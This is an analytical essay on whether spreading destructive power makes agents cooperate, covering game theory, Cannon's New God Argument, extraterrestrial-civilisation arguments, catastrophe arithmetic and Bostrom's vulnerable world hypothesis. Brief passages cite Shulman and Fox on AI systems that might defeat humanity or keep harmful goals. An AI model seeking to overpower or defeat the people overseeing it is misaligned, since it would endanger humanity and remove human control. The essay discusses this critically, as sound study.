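# Does Greater Power Make Agents Cooperate? Mutual Vulnerability and Restraint When Power Is Decentralised

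## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

The claim that greater power makes agents cooperate belongs to game theory and the theory of international politics, which study what parties do when each one's best move depends on the others'. An agent here is anything that makes choices and has something to lose, such as a person, a clan, a state or conceivably a machine. The reasoning is that as more agents gain the power to destroy one another, each has more to fear from conflict, so they cooperate more. In *Mormon Projections on Superintelligent Communities*, the Mormon transhumanist Cannon (2018) applied this reasoning to imagined communities of beings far more capable than humans. He wrote that such beings would have an "increasingly powerful incentive to cooperate", because a member that looked like a threat would alarm the rest. At the limit, he pictured a community in which every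 member is nearly able to destroy the whole community.

### Four things that "power" can mean

*Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving* (Cannon, 2021) uses "power" "in the broadest sense", to include control, authority, influence and ability. Most kinds of power in this sense, such as a neighbour's ability to bake bread, give others no reason for caution, but his ability to burn down a barn does. The claim therefore needs a narrower concept, the power to harm, which is how much damage an agent can do to others if it chooses. Even then, whether the claim holds depends heavily on how many agents have that power, how equal they are in it, and how well they can defend themselves.

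Suppose three neighbours, Dana, Piet and Olga, share a well and quarrel over it. Their weapons are fists at first and later bombs, each powerful enough to flatten a farm and kill everyone on it.

| What they have | Worst harm one can do | How many can do it | How equal they are | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fists | A broken nose | Three | Piet is twice as strong | A locked door |
| A gun each | A death | Three | Nearly equal | A stone wall |
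| A gun each, and a bomb for Olga | A farm and everyone on it | One | Very unequal | None against the bomb |
| A bomb each | A farm and everyone on it | Three | Equal | None |
| A bomb each, and a deep shelter for Olga | A farm and everyone on it | Three | Equal in weapons | Good for Olga, none for the others |

The weapons get deadlier from the first row to the third, but the other columns don't follow the same pattern. Guns make the three neighbours more equal than fists did, since Piet's strength no longer counts for much. When only Olga has a bomb, they are less equal than they were with fists or guns. Once Dana and Piet have bombs too, the worst that one neighbour can do to another stays the same, but Olga has a reason for caution that she lacked before. In the last row everyone has the same weapons as before, but Olga has dug a shelter, so she has much less to fear from a fight than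 Dana or Piet.

The claim is really about cases where power is decentralised and the agents are mutually vulnerable. Power is decentralised when many agents hold it and none of them can overrule or disarm the rest. Agents are mutually vulnerable when each can do the others grave harm and cannot prevent them from doing the same. Both conditions hold when everyone has a bomb and no one has a shelter. Once Olga has her shelter, the bombs are as widely spread as before, but the vulnerability is no longer mutual.

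Everyone in a population can become more powerful at once if power means the ability to hurt others, but not if it means being stronger than them. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Schelling separated the power to hurt from the strength to seize or hold things. Strength is relative, and opposing strengths can cancel out, whereas Dana's injuries do nothing to reduce Piet's. Two sides may therefore both be able to hurt each other terribly, even though they cannot both overpower each other.

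For a similar reason, a forecast of how the parties will fare needs to include the ease of defence as well as the deadliness of the weapons. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is strong, because a small stock of arms is then enough to deter an attack. As attack gets easier, their welfare falls, then partly recovers.

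The number of agents and their equality raise a different problem, which Cannon discusses as an objection. Breaking up a central power can lead to tribalism and war, so decentralisation seems to produce the opposite of cooperation. He replies that tribalism only fragments power, leaving it centralised inside some of the fragments, whereas true decentralisation spreads it throughout a system by design. The distinction has some merit, because three clans, each under a chief, distribute power differently from thirty armed households. But researchers have to classify a system by who holds power in it before they know who fought. Otherwise they could call every decentralised system that goes to war "fragmented", and no case could ever count against the claim.

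### Everyone's power, or one agent's

"Greater power makes agents cooperate" can mean that a population cooperates more as everyone's power rises, which compares the neighbours with fists to the same neighbours with bombs. It can also mean that the stronger agent within a population cooperates more than the weaker ones, which compares Piet with Dana on a single afternoon.

The argument from fear supports, at best, the claim that a population of agents cooperates more when all of them become more powerful. For a single strong agent, it tends to support the opposite conclusion, since the strong usually have less to fear. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that a state which becomes invulnerable by being more powerful than most others can use that position to exploit them. The more vulnerable states then grow apprehensive and arm, and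 cooperation becomes less likely. Cannon himself regards an intelligence that can get what it needs without anyone's help or permission as unpredictable and hence untrustworthy, and one that depends on others as safer. Someone can therefore believe that a world of powerful agents would be peaceful without believing that the most powerful agent in it would behave well. So a finding about how strong agents treat weak ones, in either direction, does not settle what happens when everybody becomes stronger.

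### One table and the games it can describe

Whether fear produces peace depends on what each side would gain or lose from each combination of choices. For now, the example includes only Dana and Piet, not Olga. Each decides whether to hold back or attack without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented, higher numbers are better, and Dana's payoff comes first.

| | Piet holds back | Piet attacks |
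|---|---|---|
| **Dana holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Dana attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Piet holds back, Dana gets 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If Piet attacks, she gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for her whatever he does, and the same is true for him, so both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls the four payoffs temptation (T, here 4), reward (R, 3), punishment (P, 1) and the sucker's payoff (S, 0). Any game in which T > R > P > S has the same structure. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

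Suppose the weapons were far more destructive, so that mutual attack gives each neighbour −8 and holding back under attack gives −10. Dana's decision does not change. Attacking still pays more than holding back, 4 rather than 3 if Piet is peaceful and −8 rather than −10 if he isn't. The neighbours have much more to fear, but they still attack each other. In a single encounter, their choices depend on the order of the payoffs, which can stay the same when the bad outcomes get worse.

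The order of the payoffs changes if an attack also harms the attacker. If each neighbour in the original table could hit back even after a surprise attack, the payoff from attacking a peaceful neighbour might drop from 4 to 2 for both of them. Dana's best reply would then be to hold back if Piet holds back and to attack if he attacks. The same is true for Piet, so the game has two Nash equilibria, one peaceful and one violent, and both neighbours prefer the peaceful one. Games with several equilibria, in which each player wants to match what the other does, are coordination games. This one is called the stag hunt, or assurance game, after a fable of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Neither Dana nor Piet wants to exploit the other any more, but each needs assurance that the other will hold back. With these numbers, Dana should hold back only if she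 thinks Piet is at least as likely to hold back as to attack.

The power to harm affects more than one payoff in the table, and its effects on cooperation can conflict. Jervis distinguishes the loss from being exploited while cooperating (a low S) from the loss from a general breakdown (a low P). Cooperation is most likely, in his account, when being exploited does little harm and a breakdown does a great deal. Fear of a breakdown gives an agent a reason to keep the peace, but fear of exploitation makes it jumpy, since waiting to see what the other does may be fatal. Deadlier weapons tend to increase both losses, and they may also create a first-strike advantage, a gain from attacking before the other side does. We therefore can't infer from the destructiveness of weapons alone whether agents will cooperate.

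Neighbours also meet more than once. In a repeated game the players face the same table round after round and can respond to what happened earlier. How much the future weighs with them depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply the value of each successive round. One can also read δ as the probability that there will be another round. Suppose Dana and Piet, back in the original prisoner's dilemma, both follow a harsh rule: hold back until the other attacks, then attack for ever. Holding back for good is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Attacking now brings T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Peace holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which works out as

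δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the original numbers, neither neighbour gains by breaking the peace if each round is at least one-third as valuable as the one before it.

The repeated game gives the claim some support. With the deadlier weapons, where P is −8, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/12. The worse the feud that would follow, the less patience it takes to avoid starting one. But the calculation assumes that both players survive to fight the feud. If Dana's first bomb kills Piet, there are no later rounds with him, and nobody punishes her unless Olga does. The calculation also assumes that nobody knows when the game will end. If both players know which round is the last, they will attack in it because they have nothing left to protect. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Even with a high δ,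 permanent attack by both sides remains an equilibrium, so repetition makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Restraint, cooperation and goodwill

The table treated "holding back" as a single move, but in life it can mean several things. The least of them is restraint, which means not using the power one has to do harm. Neighbours who had only fists showed no restraint by not bombing each other, because they had no bombs. Since restraint depends on how much harm one could do, it is hard to measure. Suppose the harm each neighbour could do in a year rises a hundredfold while the harm they actually do triples. They are using a far smaller share of their power, which looks like a great advance in restraint, but three times as many people are dying. Anyone who holds that cooperation rises with power should say whether they mean that agents use a smaller share of their power or that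 they do less harm, because survival depends on the harm done.

Cooperation means accepting a loss, or forgoing a gain, for a joint benefit. Restraint is its minimal form. Neighbours who don't destroy one another's farms show restraint, even if they never repair the well. Their cooperation may be sufficient, meaning that it keeps the risk of shared destruction low. It would still fall well short of optimal cooperation, which leaves no joint gain unused. The argument from fear applies mainly to restraint. Fear gives Dana a reason not to bomb Piet, but it gives her a reason to help with the well only if a broken well is likely to start a fight.

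Cooperation that rests on threats is still cooperation. In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Keohane (1984) contrasts cooperation with harmony, in which each party's self-interested conduct happens to suit the others and nobody has to adjust. He sees cooperation as a response to conflict or the prospect of it. Punishments as well as promises can bring it about, and the parties need not be equals. If Dana and Piet never fight because each has a well, that is harmony, and their weapons did not cause it.

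Bargaining doesn't require goodwill, which is concern for the other party for its own sake. Schelling points out that adversaries need some common interest, but the wish to avoid mutual damage is enough. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Baier defines trust as reliance on another's goodwill. She writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust," since we can count on people's habits or fear without expecting any kindness from them. Her example is a shopper who no longer trusts the other customers not to poison the food, but relies on their fear of the security guards.

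Not everyone accepts that trust requires goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects the objections, among them that people seem to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill. It also describes Russell Hardin's rival view, on which a person is trustworthy if their own interest in keeping a relationship going leads them to take the other's interests into account. Trust of this kind needs no kindness, but I doubt that mutual vulnerability produces even this when fear is the only motive, because a neighbour who only feared Olga's bomb would be relieved to see her go and so would have no interest in keeping the relationship going.

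Cannon argues that cooperation pushed far enough becomes "practically indistinguishable from compassion", at least to an outside observer. That may be true while all the neighbours have bombs and no shelters. The difference appears when Olga finishes digging her shelter, because fear then gives her little reason for restraint, and she has to care what happens to Dana and Piet to have much reason left.

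## The argument that only cooperative civilisations survive great power

Cannon's remark about compassion belongs to a larger argument for faith in God. He and Joseph West wrote the first version in 2008, as he recounts in *Evolution of the New God Argument* (2019), and he has revised it many times since. One half, the Creation Argument, is about whether a superhuman civilisation made our world, perhaps as a simulation. The other half, the Compassion Argument, is about whether such a civilisation would be kinder than ours. Only the Compassion Argument bears on power and cooperation, and readers can judge it without taking a view on God or simulated worlds.

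### The premises

The current form, from July 2026, appears in Cannon's *New God Argument Version 4.0* (2026). Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Humanity probably will not die out before it becomes a superhuman civilisation.
2. Either humanity probably will die out before then, or it probably will centralise power once it is superhuman, or superhuman civilisations probably would be more compassionate than we are.
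3. Once it is superhuman, humanity probably will decentralise power.
4. So superhuman civilisations probably would be more compassionate than we are.

Cannon uses "centralised power" to mean a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can challenge. He calls the survival premise the "Courage Assumption". He admits that it may be false and doesn't offer it as a forecast, but argues that we may have practical or moral reasons to trust it and even to make it true.

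The argument's form is valid. If one of three things must be true, and we rule out extinction and the singleton, only compassion remains. The one formal difficulty is the word "probably". In *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, a peer-reviewed critique of an earlier version of the argument, the philosopher Wójtowicz (2025) points out that the deduction works only if "probably" means a chance above 50%. He cites a survey in which people took the word to mean anything from 45% to 85%. If a 45% chance counts as probable, an event and its opposite could both be probable, so showing that one was probable wouldn't rule out the other.

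Reading "probably" as "more than 50%" repairs the logic, but it makes the three-way premise harder to satisfy. Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of dying out. If it survives, it has a 60% chance of decentralising power, and a decentralised civilisation has a 70% chance of being kinder than ours, while singletons are never kinder. Survival and decentralisation are both probable, as Cannon assumes, but the chance that a superhuman civilisation would be kinder is only 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. None of the three options is probable, so the premise is false, even though decentralisation usually leads to compassion. For the premise to be true with the other numbers unchanged, "usually" would have to mean more than 83% of the time.

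The argument therefore depends entirely on the three-way premise. To resist it, a critic needs to describe a civilisation that survives, spreads power widely and is no kinder than ours. Its members might have good shelters, live on planets too far apart to hurt one another, or have been lucky so far. They might also loathe one another and hold back only because they fear retaliation. Cannon has to show that such civilisations would be rare. Wójtowicz reduces the argument to a single inference, from growing decentralised destructive capacity to growing compassion. He finds it realistic that destructive capacity will grow, but calls Cannon's reasons for the inference "hardly convincing".

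### How destructive capacity became power

Earlier versions gave a more specific reason for the inference. In *Theological Implications of the New God Argument* (2010), Cannon argued that our ability to destroy has grown faster than our ability to defend ourselves. Gunpowder defeated walls, oceans no longer protect anyone from missiles, and nobody has a practical defence against a nuclear explosion. He proposed that we have survived this widening gap because of benevolence, "encouraged by self interest". If other civilisations faced the same gap, those that survived it are probably more benevolent than we are.

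This version has an advantage, because a gap between attack and defence is close to what makes agents vulnerable to one another. By April 2015 the premise no longer mentioned defence. In *New God Argument Version 3.1* (2015), published in *Theology and Science*, it was only that our descendants would have more destructive capacity than we do. That could be true even if everyone had a deep shelter, in which case nobody would need to be any kinder.

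Two months later, Cannon (2015) added the word "decentralized" in *New God Argument Version 3.2*. He did so because he thought it possible, though unlikely, that destructive capacity in very few hands could grow without anyone having to become more cooperative. The change narrowed the argument but made it much more plausible, since a lone ruler who held all the weapons would have nobody to fear. By 2026, this exception had become one of the three options in the main premise.

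In *New God Argument Version 3.4* (2019), Cannon replaced "destructive capacity" with "power". He now regards the older versions as weaker special cases of the latest one. The latest version makes a broader claim that needs broader support, but the reasoning from danger still applies only to the power to harm.

### Why equals might cooperate

Cannon calls his case for the wider claim the decentralisation hypothesis. It starts from two ideas about intelligence. The first, "semi-orthogonality", is that we mostly can't predict an agent's ultimate goals from its intelligence. He adds "semi" because some goals are too complex for some minds and others destroy whoever holds them. The second, "convergence", is that nearly any goal takes resources, so agents with quite different aims will want the same things. When they meet, they have to choose between conquest and cooperation. An agent that depends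 on others will treat cooperation as a means to its own ends, whatever those are. Cannon concludes that we should spread power so widely that no agent can do without the rest.

None of this requires goodwill, which is a strength of the argument. But the argument mixes need with fear, and fear alone gives Dana no reason to want Piet around. Spreading power might make people fear each other more without making them need each other more.

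Cannon adds that agents of roughly equal power are more likely to cooperate. Shulman (2010) supports part of this in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, which considers AI systems that might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. A lower chance of winning makes fighting less attractive compared with cooperating. But the choice depends on how much the AI expects to gain from each, so roughly equal power favours cooperation only if peace is worth enough to both sides.

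Cannon's own account also describes an arms race. He writes that so long as power is decentralised, every intelligence has a strong incentive to seek more of it, because others may take the risk if it doesn't, and may then use their advantage against it. He expects the others to band together against any agent that grows exceptionally strong, and perhaps they would. But decentralised power then gives agents reasons both to cooperate and to race, and his premises don't settle which is stronger. Thomas Hobbes started from people who can all kill one another and concluded that they need a common ruler.

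His distinction between decentralisation and fragmentation creates another problem. A world of ten heavily armed blocs, each under one ruler, fits none of his three options. It isn't a singleton, because each bloc has nine rivals, and it isn't decentralised in his sense, because power inside each bloc is concentrated. He could count the blocs as decentralised anyway, but then he would have to explain why ten dictators with terrible weapons would become compassionate. If he counted them as centralised instead, assuming decentralisation would mean assuming that the blocs will dissolve from within as well as hold one another in check, which is a much stronger assumption than the absence of a world ruler.

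### Incentive and selection

Danger could produce a population of cooperative civilisations in two ways. It could act as an incentive, where civilisations see the danger and change their behaviour, or as a selection effect, where no civilisation changes but the uncooperative ones die. Cannon relies on both. In the 2019 version, he relies on the incentive, with growing mutual risk "hopefully" leading to more cooperation. In *Evil Gods will rise and fall they must* (2013), he relies on selection, arguing that posthumans without enough benevolence would not have lasted long enough to gain great power.

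To see what selection can do by itself, suppose 1,000 civilisations have just acquired weapons that could destroy them. In this invented example, 10% are cooperative and each have a 90% chance of surviving, while the others each have a 1% chance.

| | At the start | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 100 | 90 |
| Uncooperative | 900 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 99 |

About 91% of the survivors are cooperative because most of the uncooperative civilisations were destroyed, not because great power made any civilisation peaceful. A visitor who met only survivors might well conclude otherwise. Selection can be used to predict what survivors will be like, but it doesn't make a civilisation that is still at risk any safer. About 90% of all the civilisations were destroyed, so one that doesn't know which kind it is has about a 10% chance of survival.

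Now suppose the danger also works as an incentive and frightens half of the uncooperative civilisations into cooperating. Then 550 are cooperative, and 495 of those survive, along with four or five of the others. The cooperative share of survivors rises only from 91% to 99%, but the number of survivors is five times as large. Survivors look much the same whether or not danger changes anyone's behaviour, so we can't learn from them which mechanism was at work.

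The example also shows how much the survival premise assumes. If only 10% of civilisations are cooperative, the premise is false, because the chance of surviving is far below one half. At these rates, just over 55% of civilisations would have to end up cooperative, either from the start or because danger changed them, for survival to be more likely than not. So anyone who trusts that we will probably survive already trusts that we will probably be one of the cooperative civilisations. Cannon might accept this, since he presents the premise as an act of courage, but it means that much of the hope in his conclusion comes from the premise.

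The share of survivors that are cooperative depends on how deadly it is to be uncooperative. If the uncooperative civilisations had a 0.3 chance of surviving instead of 0.01, 270 of them would be left and only a quarter of survivors would be cooperative. Selection also favours anything else that keeps a civilisation alive. If 100 of the original 900 were singletons that survived as often as the cooperative civilisations, 90 of them would survive too, and cooperative civilisations would no longer be in the majority.

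Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence for either mechanism. Cannon starts his history of weapons with the spear, but for nearly all the time since then nobody could have wiped out humanity, so our survival didn't depend on anyone's benevolence. The relevant period begins with nuclear weapons. We have survived it so far, but luck or fear could explain that as well as benevolence could, and we could not have observed our own extinction.

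A further problem is which members of a civilisation have to be benevolent. In *New God Argument Challenges* (2010), a Latter-day Saint who blogs as Vblogger objected that nothing in the argument rules out cruel people gaining power. The posthuman god it described seemed to her more likely to resemble Hitler than Mother Teresa. Cannon replied in *Perspective on the Benevolence Argument* (2010) that not everyone has to improve, only people "on the whole and among the empowered". That is a fair answer when a few responsible people control the weapons, but it works much less well in the decentralised world he later emphasised. If every member can come close to destroying the community, the average member's kindness is little protection against the worst one. Cannon accepts that evil superintelligences may occasionally arise, and he calls for technological counter-measures and "compassionate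 education" to deal with them.

### The same argument about extraterrestrials

Writers on extraterrestrial life reasoned this way long before Cannon did. daviddarling.info's *Hazards to extraterrestrial civilizations* quotes two extremes imagined by the astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan. A technical civilisation might destroy itself within a century of becoming able to communicate between the stars, or it might learn to live with itself, after which it would be unlikely to destroy itself and might last far longer than 100 million years. Sagan elsewhere thought it pointless to worry about the intentions of an advanced civilisation, because its long survival probably meant that its members had "learned to live with themselves and others". The psychologist Albert Harrison argued similarly, in *The Relative Stability of Belligerent and Peaceful Societies* (2000), that peaceful societies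 tend to outlast belligerent ones, so any we hear from are likely to be peaceful.

Sagan was more guarded in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He wrote that some civilisations limit what their members may do and survive, while others, "not so lucky or so prudent", perish. If some reckless civilisations survive by luck, survival is weaker evidence of good character.

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, also think it plausible that uncooperative civilisations die out sooner, though they note reasons to suspect that evolution could take a less desirable course. They distinguish a universalist civilisation, which values everyone's interests, from a selfish one, which values only its own. A civilisation whose members cooperate with one another could still be selfish in this sense. The fact that a civilisation has not destroyed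 itself is therefore evidence of how its members treat one another, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat us.

Gilster and Cooper (2020) reject the inference outright in *SETI and Altruism*, calling its logic faulty. They add that many academics have questioned Steven Pinker's case that humans are becoming more peaceful, which Cannon had recommended as evidence for growing benevolence. In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent points out that all living things have presumably evolved to compete for scarce resources, so a species that controls many of them has probably kept a strong urge to survive and reproduce. Selection may thus have favoured competitors for billions of years before weapons made them less likely to survive.

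A civilisation also doesn't need to be benevolent to be restrained. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, argues from the Cold War that fear of retaliation would usually be enough to prevent an unprovoked attack. By his figures, a civilisation capable of interstellar travel could also do great harm, since a one-tonne probe at half the speed of light would hit with about half the energy of the world's entire nuclear stockpile. He mentions simulations in which "pacifistic" civilisations tend to outcompete aggressive ones, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He also thinks that a civilisation confined to one planetary system may be the most dangerous kind, because being so easy to destroy may make it want to strike first.

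The newest and boldest version is in Borisenko's *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that cooperative civilisations defend one another against hostile ones and so come to dominate the galaxy. Even if cooperation began as something like a random gene, he argues, it would spread, and hostile civilisations would be rare anomalies. This account doesn't need hostile civilisations to destroy themselves, because cooperative ones destroy them. That could work if the cooperators can recognise a threat and reach it in time, but they would also have to be quite ready to use force. Borisenko has no observed civilisation on which to test any of this, but he still concludes that a benevolent civilisation very probably exists within 100 light years of us.

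### From cooperation to compassion

Even if only cooperative civilisations survive, Cannon still has to show that they are compassionate. His definition in *New God Argument Version 3.3* (2016) partly closes this gap, because it describes compassion as the "capacity to refrain from thwarting or to assist with achieving goals". Restraint alone meets this definition, so a neighbour who leaves Dana's farm alone only because she fears Dana's bomb would count as compassionate. Wójtowicz instead uses the dictionary sense, which includes sorrow at others' suffering and a wish to help, and asks towards whom superhumans would feel it. He adds that if transhumanists are right that posthumans won't suffer, it is unclear what value compassion would still have.

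Cannon partly answers this by explaining that compassion is the effect he predicts and need not be a feeling. He also concedes that, at any given level of decentralised power, a civilisation needs only enough cooperation to survive. He reaches "sublime compassion" by assuming that power will keep growing and that the need for cooperation will grow with it. But deadlier weapons may require only more reliable restraint, not more generosity.

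Joshua Fox raised a more basic objection in a talk that Cannon discusses in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). Fox distinguished benevolence as a means to an end from benevolence for its own sake. Benevolence as a means depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward, and humans may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Fox and Carl Shulman also considered whether an AI might come to value human welfare for its own sake, and thought this unlikely unless its designers deliberately brought it about. One reason, according to a summary on the forum LessWrong, is that an agent that changes its goals usually becomes less likely to achieve the original ones. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, likewise expects a superintelligence to keep bad goals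 once it has them, however good it is at moral judgement.

Cannon agreed that engineers should not count on benevolence to appear by itself, but he disputed some of the reasoning. Fox had used our treatment of horses to show how little the strong owe the weak, and Cannon pointed to the growing influence of the animal rights movement. This is a good reply to the claim that the strong never become kinder, but it doesn't show that danger makes them kinder, because horses are no more able to punish us than they used to be. He also asked whether a system that destroyed the conditions for its own goals, such as everything that makes chess possible in order to win at chess, would deserve to be called superintelligent. Perhaps it wouldn't, but a system can preserve what its goals require without preserving us. His best point is that minds and even existing programs have competing goals whose influence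 varies with the situation, so an AI's conduct might well change over time, though he gave no strong reason to think it would improve.

Fox's objection is much weaker when agents are roughly equal in power, because equals can monitor and punish one another. Cannon largely accommodates the objection by making decentralisation a condition, but it still applies to anyone too weak to be one of the equals. Cannon holds that morality is essentially cooperation, so whatever encourages cooperation also encourages morality. However, superhumans could cooperate flawlessly with one another while having nothing to gain from cooperating with people like us and nothing to fear from us if they didn't.

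## How much cooperation survival requires

Cannon concedes that a civilisation needs only enough cooperation to survive, but he doesn't work out how much that is. The amount depends on how long the civilisation has to last, how much risk it will accept and how many of its members could destroy it. Cooperation might be enough, for example, if it kept the risk of shared destruction below 10% a century.

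A group's cooperation can be sufficient for survival without being optimal, and it can also be optimal without being sufficient. Suppose Dana, Piet and Olga all have bombs, and Olga takes most of the water. The other two hate her, and the pump stays broken because nobody will pay for a part that the others would use. If all three are careful and none of them would ever set off a bomb, their cooperation is still sufficient. The unfairness threatens their survival only if it makes someone more likely to use a bomb, which it may well do.

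Suppose a village has a thousand people who all have bombs, share everything and settle their disputes kindly, but one of them wants everyone dead. Their cooperation is nearly perfect, but it isn't enough to ensure that they survive. It may even be optimal in the strict sense that no available change would benefit everyone. If the would-be destroyer wants nothing else, stopping him makes him worse off, so not all the villagers would gain from it.

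### The arithmetic of many agents

Suppose that N agents can each cause a catastrophe that ends everything, and that each has the same small chance q of doing so in any year, whatever the others do. One agent gets through a year without causing it with probability 1 − q. All N agents do so with probability (1 − q)^N, and they keep it up for T years with probability (1 − q)^(NT). When q is small, 1 − q is almost exactly e^(−q), where e is about 2.718, so

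chance of survival ≈ e^(−NqT).

| Agents (N) | Yearly chance for each (q) | Risk in one year | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Practically none |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 90% |

With 10,000 agents and the original q, we should expect one attempt a year on average. The yearly risk is 63% rather than 100% because some years would have several attempts and others none. To get back to a 90% chance of surviving the century, every agent has to become a thousand times more reliable.

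As more agents gain dangerous weapons, their restraint has to grow at least in proportion to their number to keep the total risk from rising. If a thousand times as many agents could destroy the world and each became a hundred times less likely to do it, the yearly risk would still be about ten times higher than before.

### Small risks that never stop

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given year, provided none has happened yet. For the ten agents it stays at 0.1% for ever. Their chance of survival is 90% over a century, 37% over a thousand years and 1 in 22,000 over ten thousand. If the hazard were ten times lower, they would have the same chances over periods ten times as long, but under any constant hazard above zero, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over time.

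Lasting survival therefore requires the hazard to keep falling fast enough. If each year's hazard is small, the chance of surviving for ever is about e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards in all future years. This chance is above zero only if H is finite. Suppose the hazards in the first century add up to 0.1, and each later century has half the hazard of the one before. Then H = 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 82%.

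A slower decline in hazard may not be enough for indefinite survival. If the hazard in the second century is one half of that in the first, in the third one third, in the fourth one quarter, and so on, the total hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. But the total grows so slowly that the chance of survival stays above one half for more than 50,000 years, which might be long enough for a civilisation that does not aim to last forever.

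Both conditions become harder to meet as the number of dangerous agents grows. If N rises by 2% a year, q must fall by about 2% a year just to keep the hazard constant.

### The worst member and the honest mistake

Real agents differ, so we should replace Nq with the sum of each agent's chance. Suppose that one of the 10,000 agents has a chance of 1 in 100, while the rest still have a chance of 1 in 10 million each. The group's chance of surviving a century drops from 90% to 33%. Making every other agent ten times safer would raise it only to 36%, whereas stopping the dangerous agent would bring it back to 90%. The average still determines the result, but one agent accounts for most of that average, so we learn very little about the group's risk from how a typical agent behaves.

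Accidents matter as much as attacks. If none of 10,000 agents wants to harm anyone, but each has a one-in-a-million chance every year of making a mistake that kills them all, their chance of surviving a century is 37%, and kindness improves it only if it makes them more careful.

Neither its own vulnerability nor a treaty stopped the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons. *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (Esvelt, 2026) describes how it developed a weaponised strain of smallpox, although those in charge accepted that using it in war would probably harm the Soviet population too. A 1971 smallpox outbreak in the town of Aralsk, which investigators later linked to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, stayed secret for decades. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention the following year but kept the programme going, so its signature didn't make anyone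 much safer.

### Sotos's model of biotechnology

The physician Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies the same arithmetic to whole civilisations. He assumes that the first attack or accident always ends a civilisation, and he counts a civilisation as ended once it can no longer communicate between the stars, even if some of its members survive. In the notation used here, a civilisation's median lifetime is then about 0.7/(Nq) years.

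Sotos thinks N is about two today: the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how large it might become, he searched the medical database PubMed for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found over 1.5 million authors, almost 180,000 of whom had published at least five such papers. He takes this as evidence that many people are skilled in these techniques, but doesn't suggest that they could end civilisation now, since N includes only those who could both make a weapon and deliver it.

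If new techniques raised N to 10,000 and q was 1 in 10 million, the accumulated risk would reach 1% in about ten years. Sotos also imagines a million hospital workers who routinely engineer contagious viruses to treat cancer. To keep the ten-year risk at 1%, each would need a q below one in a billion, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". He includes mistakes in q as well as malice, and mentions that he fell ill in early 1978 during a pandemic that came from a laboratory-preserved organism.

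Nobody has measured q, however, and the results depend heavily on it. With a million capable people, a q of one in a billion gives a median lifetime of about 700 years, and a q of one in a million gives about eight months. We can use the model to work out how reliable people would have to be, but not to predict how long we will survive.

Survival also depends on whether a single attack is enough to end a civilisation. Sotos was generalising a 2013 model by J. Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. Cooper's civilisations last 8,000 years on average, but those figures imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year, so for nearly all of the 8,000 years the population must be a small remnant with few attackers left.

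### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a wider range of dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone opposes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

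| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's illustration | Effect on N and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | N is very large |
| 2a | Powerful agents have an incentive to cause destruction | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | N is small but q is high |
| 2b | Many agents gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to a disaster | Global warming several times worse than ours | The formula doesn't apply, since no single agent can cause the disaster |
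| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | q is high but looks negligible |

Type 0 is the clearest case in which cooperation can fail to protect anyone. By definition, the agents would go ahead even if they coordinated perfectly, because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. Bostrom's example is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. American scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium would contribute. Other scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

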